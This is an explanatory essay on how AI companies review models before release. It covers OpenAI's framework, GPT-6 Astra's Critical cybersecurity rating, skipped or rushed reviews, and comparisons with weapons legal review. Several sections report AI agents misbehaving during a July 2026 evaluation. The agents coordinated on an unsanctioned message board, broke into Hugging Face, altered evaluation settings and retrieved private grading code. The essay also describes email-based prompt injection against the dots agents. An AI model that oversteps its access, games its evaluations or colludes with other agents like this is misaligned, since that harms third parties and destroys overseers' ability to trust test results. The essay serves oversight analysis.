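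The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Its recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. It sends all its recommendations to OpenAI Leadership, which in the framework means the chief executive or a designee.

Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair. A member who often objected could therefore lose the seat within a year, though nothing suggests this has happened.

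The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024, is the main check on the company's leadership. That September, chief executive Sam Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, the committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. The April framework gives it "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, while the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee can only use these powers well if it learns of a problem in time, and most of its information presumably comes from the executives it oversees.

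Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. This is a useful safeguard because a researcher who knows a test went badly can at least find out whether the reviewers heard about it.

### GPT-6 Astra's path to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model that the company placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

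OpenAI took the first public step four weeks earlier, on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The tests that followed, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), show how much judgement goes into a threshold decision.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because in one task the model had failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. On flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, it succeeded 31.5% of the time. Experts then gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of the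 browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

The results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to develop attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI applied the Critical label even though it could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not many. This is evidence that the review can go against the company's commercial interest.

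The other two categories were biology and self-improvement. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology because it passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical. The company judged Astra to be below High in self-improvement after it fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research.

According to OpenAI, the internal Safeguards Report then informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. In that account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the group attached conditions or whether leadership accepted them all, and it doesn't mention the board committee. The committee could have reviewed the decision, but the framework didn't require its approval.

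OpenAI released the model in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that only a small group of testers would initially have the advanced cybersecurity functions.

OpenAI seems to have launched Astra without first publishing the framework update it had planned. In 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, it was to "halt further development" of such a model. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training and delay the release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also promised on 18 August to revise the framework.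 The group may have had an internal standard for Critical safeguards, but if so, outsiders couldn't compare Astra with it.

It is also unclear who decided to slow down in August. In July, OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in other teams took over the work, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity, and no single team now has a full view of the risks. That makes the advisory group more important, since it should still see the results from every category together.

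### The joint Deployment Safety Board

For several years, the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI controlled jointly with Microsoft, also reviewed OpenAI's models. The board began as a set of procedures that the two companies established in 2021, two years before OpenAI published its first framework.

A model that met one of the companies' shared capability thresholds was due for review before its first release or "downstream deployment", as Microsoft put it in 2023. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so the second phrase seems to mean that a model could need the board's review before Microsoft deployed it, even if OpenAI had not yet released it.

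Teams from the companies prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. These covered testers' attacks on the model and, "as appropriate", evaluations by third parties. Besides reviewing the documents, the board was meant to find out what the model could do.

Microsoft alone then ran a second review, of the finished product. This division of work is sensible because a search engine that uses a model can have protections the model lacks, and can also create new risks. Before the limited preview of Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, one group of testers attacked the application and another looked for possible harm from ordinary use.

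Microsoft's claim that the board had reviewed several frontier models is plausible, although the company named only GPT-4. In its account, Microsoft doesn't explain who sat on the board, how they voted, or what happened if the companies disagreed. If both companies had to agree, each had a veto over the other, which is a stronger check than any in OpenAI's present framework. If the board only advised, it added a second opinion from a company that also wanted to sell the product. OpenAI doesn't mention the board in its 2025 framework.

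### What a release review leaves out

OpenAI's framework applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. Before the full tests, someone therefore has to judge what the model can plausibly do. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. This is better than leaving them to the product team, but it works only if someone tells the group about them.

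Because later reports can refer to existing ones, the first model at a given level should get the closest look. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because they can reuse those of earlier models. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but any mistake in the first report could carry over to every model that relies on it.

The framework covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's output) only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. The advisory group did review GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models that OpenAI added to Astra's system card on 22 September, and recommended treating both as below Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test, which is reasonable if the easier High tests predict results on the harder Critical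 ones.

A long series of small updates could be a bigger problem, as with the drone whose model changes every month. The framework doesn't specify whether staff should compare an update with the last version or with the last one that had a full review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, partly fills this gap. It allows lighter tests when an updated model comes out, and requires OpenAI to consider every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs revising.

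A significant new feature on an approved model needs review only if it makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run on Astra around the clock, each with its own cloud computer. They can read a user's email and act on it, so a stranger could try to give them instructions by sending a message. In OpenAI's new tests for this, none of 16,600 simulated attack emails succeeded. Human testers found weaknesses, however, and OpenAI changed the rules on when an agent must ask its user for confirmation. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities because it judged the conditions for exploiting them hard enough to meet. Astra was the same model OpenAI had cleared four weeks earlier, so a review of models alone would have missed these weaknesses.

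Companies use their best models internally before anyone else can. OpenAI's framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" only if they substantially advance the frontier. It also requires protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of models rated High for cybersecurity. The later governance framework is narrower, covering internal deployment "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends its safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

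Even a good rule on internal deployment can take effect too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were in a test environment, and nobody had deployed anything yet. The Pentagon's senior review has the same gap because it doesn't cover experiments, but an experimental drone is much easier to contain than software with a route to the internet.

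OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and its deployment was then restricted for a period before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's work with tools and can stop it. Before the incident, the company mainly monitored internal coding agents and large training runs, and missed some other tool use by models.

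OpenAI's 2025 framework covers OpenAI's own deployments. If another company builds a product on an approved model, the framework doesn't clearly require a new review unless OpenAI changes the conditions of access, for example by allowing customers to fine-tune the model. The joint board's rule on downstream deployment was clearer, at least for Microsoft. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, calls for a review if it makes the earlier reports inapplicable. That review has to anticipate what other people will do with the weights, since OpenAI can't recall them.

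### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

The executives who decide on releases can also change the rules governing those releases. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on any revision of the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides. The board committee is supposed to see material changes to the newer governance framework.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking its safeguards into account. The company could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if it was rated high or lower. Since April 2025, OpenAI has measured a model's capability without safeguards and then judged separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It said its earlier method, which reran the capability tests on a model with safeguards, was flawed. The new method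 makes more sense technically, because a model that refuses dangerous questions in a test may still answer them for a determined attacker. But deciding whether safeguards are sufficient gives leadership more discretion than applying a maximum rating did.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was harsher. It described the new text as clearly better, partly because it covered misaligned models in internal use, but still "underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". It described the proposed safeguards against misaligned models as worryingly weak. It also objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

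The rewrite also removed persuasion from the tracked risks, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. A year later, "harmful manipulation" appeared in the governance framework, though OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing before it.

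The most disputed addition lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Before making a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

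Suppose OpenAI requires identity checks, live monitoring and trained refusals for a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, and a rival releases an equally capable model with refusals alone. OpenAI could then drop the identity checks if it judged that this would add little risk. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards than the least careful company with a comparable model. If that company has almost none, the condition requires very little, and OpenAI's safeguards would depend mostly on its own judgement about overall risk.

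The duty to announce an adjustment is valuable, but a rival's release can also affect a decision even when no adjustment is announced. In an ordinary review, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could find weaker safeguards sufficient because a similar model was already available, and OpenAI might not regard that as an adjustment.

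### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, which paired more dangerous capabilities with stricter protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the requirement that Anthropic "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. As quoted, the requirement didn't depend on what other companies did.

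Version 3.0 ended that commitment. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by the news site Firstpost. Anthropic (2026) also said the new version resulted from more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by someone who led the policy's rewrite, gives the fullest defence of the change. It concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause even if other companies didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Its author had argued for the change for about a year, thought that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and welcomed the new risk reports and the move towards outside review. A related argument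 is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones continue.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

The critics have the better argument about the value of the original promise. Competition and weak regulation were both foreseeable in 2023, and a commitment to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. The defenders are probably right that the new text describes more accurately what Anthropic would do. An accurate description is better than a promise that outsiders wrongly rely on, but it doesn't stop a release.

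The change also affects what a reviewer can demand. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified which protections each capability level required to keep risk acceptable. A reviewer could check a model against that list, and a missing protection was a reason to stop. A risk report can contain more information without specifying how much risk is too much. Outside reviewers may find errors in Anthropic's reasoning, but their criticism will delay a model only if the company's decision-makers choose to act on it or public pressure makes them.

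The new policy separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Like OpenAI's clause, the appendix appears to make some of the company's obligations depend on its rivals. Reviewers at either company may therefore need to know what a competitor has released and how well it is protected to tell whether their own model's safeguards are good enough.

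## When have AI companies released models outside their own review?

In the clearest case, in 2022, Microsoft showed some users in India results from an early version of GPT-4 before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the model. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Most of the other known cases are less serious or less certain. Companies have rushed a review, released a model without the usual safety report, or read their own rules more narrowly than critics did. The most serious harm, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, happened during testing, before any release review was due.

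### An early GPT-4 in India

The joint Deployment Safety Board had to review models above a capability threshold before release, but outsiders did not know what the threshold was. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) were still asking OpenAI about it two years after the test. But the companies evidently thought GPT-4 needed the board's review, since Microsoft later cited it as an example of a model the board had reviewed.

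Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that Bing, the company's search engine, had shown some users results from an early form of GPT-4. He called this "a small flight", meaning a trial on a fraction of users. He said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later (Roose, 2024).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI at the time, also says that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the model out more widely. Microsoft's admission doesn't show whether this is true. The board's later approval could mean that it examined the model and found it acceptable, or that it saw no point in objecting once people were already using it.

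Users were the first to notice Microsoft's tests of the chatbot code-named Sydney. Fortune (2023) reported in February that people in India appeared to have encountered it months before its alarming conversation with an American journalist made it famous. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. This may well have been true of the first tests, but Microsoft didn't mention that a later one had used GPT-4.

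OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the missing review by chance. According to the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, an employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Chief executive Sam Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". The public learned of it only in June 2024, when Kokotajlo spoke to the New York Times.

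The NZ Herald ran the first version of that article, with Microsoft's original reply. Shaw said the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. He reversed this after publication, citing "more research". The denial may have been an honest mistake, but if so, Microsoft could not readily tell which model it had shown to the public less than two years earlier, and therefore could not know whether it had reviewed that model.

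The test itself probably did little damage. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her view seems right, because the case is strong evidence that one partner could put a model in front of users without the other's reviewers knowing, but only weak evidence that early GPT-4 was dangerous.

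Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for "a detailed accounting of all instances" in which its products had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule that person. A full answer would show whether the India test was an isolated lapse.

### What Altman told colleagues about approvals

Two further disputes concern the same safety board, and neither clearly involves a release without review.

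In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This account is from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker similarly wrote that Toner asked for the documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" received approval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

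Both accounts probably rely on Toner, so the second adds less support than it seems to. The documents Toner requested could settle the matter, but they don't appear to be public. Neither account establishes that OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval. The safety board might have refused them, not yet reached them, or approved them later. The allegation is that the directors received false information about a review. That is serious in a different way, because they could hardly overrule a decision they thought the reviewers had endorsed.

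The other dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a video deposition for the Musk trial that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to TechYes (2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that Kwon's account didn't match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the board anyway, AI Directory reports. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

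Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Molo asked a paid expert witness, David Schizer, to assume this and several other facts. A lawyer's assumption is not evidence, and Murati's account is more credible because she said under oath that she handled the referral herself. If she is right, the review took place only because an executive questioned an exemption that nobody had granted. Had she taken Altman's word, the model might have been released without review, with little record that anyone had considered whether it needed one.

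Some of these complaints reached OpenAI's directors in the autumn of 2023. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever sent memos to three of them, based on about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, some of which came from Murati. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker investigation (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), reports that the memos accuse Altman of deceiving executives and directors about internal safety protocols. The two reporters read the memos and found many smaller alleged deceptions, each of which a reader might dismiss, but no "smoking gun". The directors fired Altman that November and reinstated him within five days.

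Altman's replies have been general. He told the New Yorker that the criticism came from his having been "too much of a conflict avoider", particularly in his first years as an executive. In court, Molo listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. The Mendocino Voice names them as Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever. Altman answered that he was not aware of the specific accusations and did not agree with them, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. His answer did not include his own account of what the safety board had approved.

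### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after adopting its Preparedness Framework. The release was the company's first big chance to apply the framework, which called for tests of catastrophic risks, with human experts and outside auditors if the risks looked high enough. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously.

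According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet the launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI warned its Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, later gave the testing time as nine days, but a member of OpenAI's preparedness team had confirmed the single week to the Post and called the timing "squeezed".

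Three people familiar with the matter revealed this in July 2024, two months after the launch. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The member of the preparedness team disagreed, saying a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

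Three facts support OpenAI's side. In April, the preparedness team and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also spent weeks on dry runs and had evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived. Finally, the week covered only the new catastrophic-risk tests. In *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report to the OECD, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers had access to successive versions of the model for several months before the launch.

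The fallback plan is the best of the three, because a bad result could change what OpenAI released without moving the launch date. Its weakness is that someone had to recognise a bad result within days. A clear failure on a biology test would probably have been enough, but an ambiguous score that called for another month of laboratory work would have been much harder to act on, and the advisory group had little time to request that work. Many employees expected the model to pass, and nothing suggests they were wrong, but a review with time to detect only obvious dangers will also pass a model with less obvious ones.

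### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI usually publishes a system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards, when it releases a model. On 14 April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 to developers without one. When a reporter asked about the omission, a spokesperson replied that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

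OpenAI later gave a fuller defence, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. It said that GPT-4.1 was faster and performed better than GPT-4o but introduced no new modalities, such as sound or video, and no new ways of interacting with the model. This is a reasonable argument for a shorter report but a weaker one for no report, because OpenAI was also advertising the model's gains in programming, and a model that gets better at programming can also get better at hacking.

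GPT-4.1 seems to have come out under the old version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, days before OpenAI replaced it. OpenAI wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that those two models were the first launch under the new version, although CyberScoop had described GPT-4.1 as the first model since OpenAI changed how it tests for safety.

Without a system card, outsiders had to rely on scattered results. SplxAI told CyberScoop that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. That figure warrants some caution because SplxAI sells security testing for AI and profits from such worries. When the model reached ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23, worse than o3, on StrongReject, an academic test of attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. The model scored 0.96 on similar attempts written by people. Those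 results look contradictory, and OpenAI would normally have explained them in a system card.

None of this shows that OpenAI skipped a review. It may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly and had the advisory group confirm that the model was far below any threshold. But OpenAI gave the public only one sentence, through a spokesperson, while the British weapons lawyers who write "non-reviews" keep that kind of decision on file with the reasons for it.

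Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later, after journalists had noticed it was missing. Google had pledged to the White House in 2023, and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, to be open about the capabilities and risks of its most advanced models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge.

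Google had called the March version experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety. After the letter, it said it was keeping its commitments. The label "experimental" put the model outside the usual reporting practice, as "not a frontier model" did for GPT-4.1. Google's label is less convincing, because anyone could use the model and Google was promoting it as its most capable. At the Pentagon, an experimental weapon is no longer exempt from senior review once troops may use it in operations. A similar rule for AI would have required Google to publish the model card on the day the public got access.

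### A complaint under California's law

Until January 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. Since then, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so critics can describe a breach as a violation of law.

In February 2026, soon after OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the protections against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The group had compared the model's system card with the framework's rule on large-scale internal use of such models.

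OpenAI argued that the protections were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help. Indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. OpenAI did not claim to have met the requirement as the group read it. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law.

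The Midas Project's reading of the text is more natural, since the requirement depends on the cybersecurity rating and doesn't mention autonomy. But OpenAI's reviewers had considered the model before its release and agreed with the narrower reading. OpenAI wrote the rule, stood to gain from the release, and also decided what the rule meant. Until a regulator or a court interprets a framework, a complaint like this one can show that a company's reading is strained but can't force the company to adopt another.

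### The July 2026 break-in

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation. It did not involve a release, so a release review would not yet have been due.

The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

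The second episode caused less outside harm but matters more for pre-deployment review, because reviewers judge a model largely by its test results. If a model can alter a test's settings or read the code that grades it, a good score may be no evidence that the model is safe, and the reviewers may not know anything is wrong.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. METR's findings are evidence about what the agents did, but the court has yet to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

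To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, testers have to let it try, so requiring such tests before release also creates a risk of harm. This complicates the conclusion that OpenAI should have reviewed the model sooner. The test itself needs a review of how well the agents are contained and who can stop them. Weapons testers have long had an equivalent in range safety, which protects people near a test whether or not the weapon ever enters service.

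### Which step failed

| Step that failed | Case | Established | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | India test, 2022 | Microsoft tested the model before any review | Whether the board tried to limit the wider rollout |
| Referral (nearly) | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati testified that she sent it to the board | Whether Altman invented a legal exemption |
| Time | GPT-4o, 2024 | The catastrophic-risk tests took about a week | Whether that was long enough |
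| Reporting to directors | GPT-4 features, 2022 | Toner's account, in two publications | What the safety board had approved |
| Reporting to the public | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | One card never came and the other came late | How thorough the internal reviews were |
| Scope | GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | OpenAI applied the narrower reading of its rule | Whether that reading is lawful |
| Scope | Hugging Face, 2026 | The harm occurred during an evaluation | Whether OpenAI should have foreseen it |

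Some cases could go in more than one row. GPT-4.1 had no system card because OpenAI did not class it as a frontier model, so the reporting failure began as a decision about scope. The claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo was also about scope, although Murati referred the model for review.

No reviewer in these cases is known to have rejected a model that the company then released anyway. Companies rarely need to overrule their reviewers if they can avoid asking them, leave them little time, or decide that the rule doesn't apply. The power to veto a release gets most of the attention in debates about safety frameworks, but it would have made little difference to the India test because the board didn't know about the test.

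The table probably understates how often referral fails. Anyone can see on release day that a system card is missing, and the press reported that GPT-4.1 had none within a day of its release. The missing review in India became public well over a year later, and only because a former employee was prepared to forfeit about $1.7 million in equity rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo became sworn evidence because one of OpenAI's founders sued the company. A missed referral could easily stay unknown at a company where no employee speaks out and there is no such lawsuit.

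## When has a review stopped or changed a deployment?

Reviews have changed how soldiers may use some weapons and how AI companies release some models. Documented cases of a review permanently stopping a deployment are much harder to find.

### Weapons that reviewers limited

Few governments, if any, have publicly named a weapon they rejected after a legal review. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite no case in which reviewers in Sweden, Norway, the United Kingdom or the United States opposed a weapon or suggested limits on it. The clearest evidence that reviews have effects comes from the Netherlands and Belgium.

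By 2017, Dutch reviewers had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence and bind all the armed forces. They can include a new review after a set period. A Dutch review therefore usually changes something, at least formally. It is harder to tell how much, because the reviewers don't publish the conditions and the army might have adopted some of them anyway. The reviewers also consider publicity and environmental harm, so a condition doesn't always show that the law constrained the weapon.

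The Belgian case is more specific. It concerns projectiles that hit people hard but aren't meant to kill them. Specialists at Belgium's Royal Military Academy fired these projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and used computers to model the impact. The country's review commission used the results to suggest lawful ways to use the weapons, and recommended guidelines for users, including safety distances. The review required some testing, and the safety distances presumably made the weapons less useful at close range. The commission's advice was not binding, but the legal review seems to have been the main reason for the limits.

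Reviews are probably more effective than they look, because some results are secret, some designs are changed early, and some sponsors are asked to withdraw before they are refused. The Pentagon classifies its review records, which contain manufacturers' proprietary data as well as military secrets. Sweden is more open, since anyone can request the delegation's unclassified decisions. But secrecy would also hide the fact that a government's lawyers had never objected to anything, so we can't assume that the cases we don't see were successes.

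### Blinding lasers

Blinding lasers are the best-known weapon that governments gave up before using it widely, but legal review was not the reason. In 1988, a US Army memorandum of law concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers, even if it blinded them, would not cause unnecessary suffering. The law already allowed armies to kill those soldiers or severely injure them in other ways.

The ICRC disagreed and held several expert meetings, and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban. In September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. In October, states adopted a similar ban in a protocol to the CCW. The Army also cancelled its rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System that autumn. It had described the device as a way to find and disable enemy sights, but critics said it could also blind people.

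The Army's lawyers may have done their job properly, since the law they applied in 1988 had no specific rule on blinding lasers. The protocol came into force in 1998, and a reviewer in a member state would now have to reject a laser designed to blind.

Perry's policy took effect faster than the treaty, but a policy is easier to reverse. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in November 2017, a year early. The Pentagon's lawyers considered the weapons lawful throughout, so legal review provided no reason to keep the limit.

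### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the key tests, and Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards, though it had not established that the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons.

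Earlier models had the protections of AI Safety Level 2, which included training to refuse dangerous requests and defences against opportunistic theft. Level 3 (ASL-3) is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't have the backing of a state. Under ASL-3, classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor questions and answers in real time) block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access to them.

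Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are very large, so a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the security team a chance to notice. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than eleven days.

Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop extended help with building a weapon, particularly through "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards. They are not meant to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic reported that the classifiers needed moderate extra computing power and might sometimes block harmless questions. These drawbacks are small compared with those of not releasing the model.

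Anthropic called the decision precautionary and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, but the policy was stricter than that. Under the version stored in May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had the ASL-3 safeguards and had passed a further assessment. Unless the company could show that Opus 4 was far enough below the thresholds, releasing it under the old safeguards would have broken the policy. The rule was unusual because it counted uncertainty against the model.

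Anthropic also made the rule easier to follow by preparing early. By the time it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had warned that a model in the near future might need ASL-3 safeguards, and it began developing them before they were required. A company that started only after a worrying test result would have had to choose between a long delay and an exception to the rule.

Anthropic kept part of the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, it still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

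Safeguards have been harder to maintain than to promise. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before it noticed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk upward, though it still rated the risk as low. A release review can require a classifier, but someone also has to check that it keeps working.

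### Restricted and delayed releases

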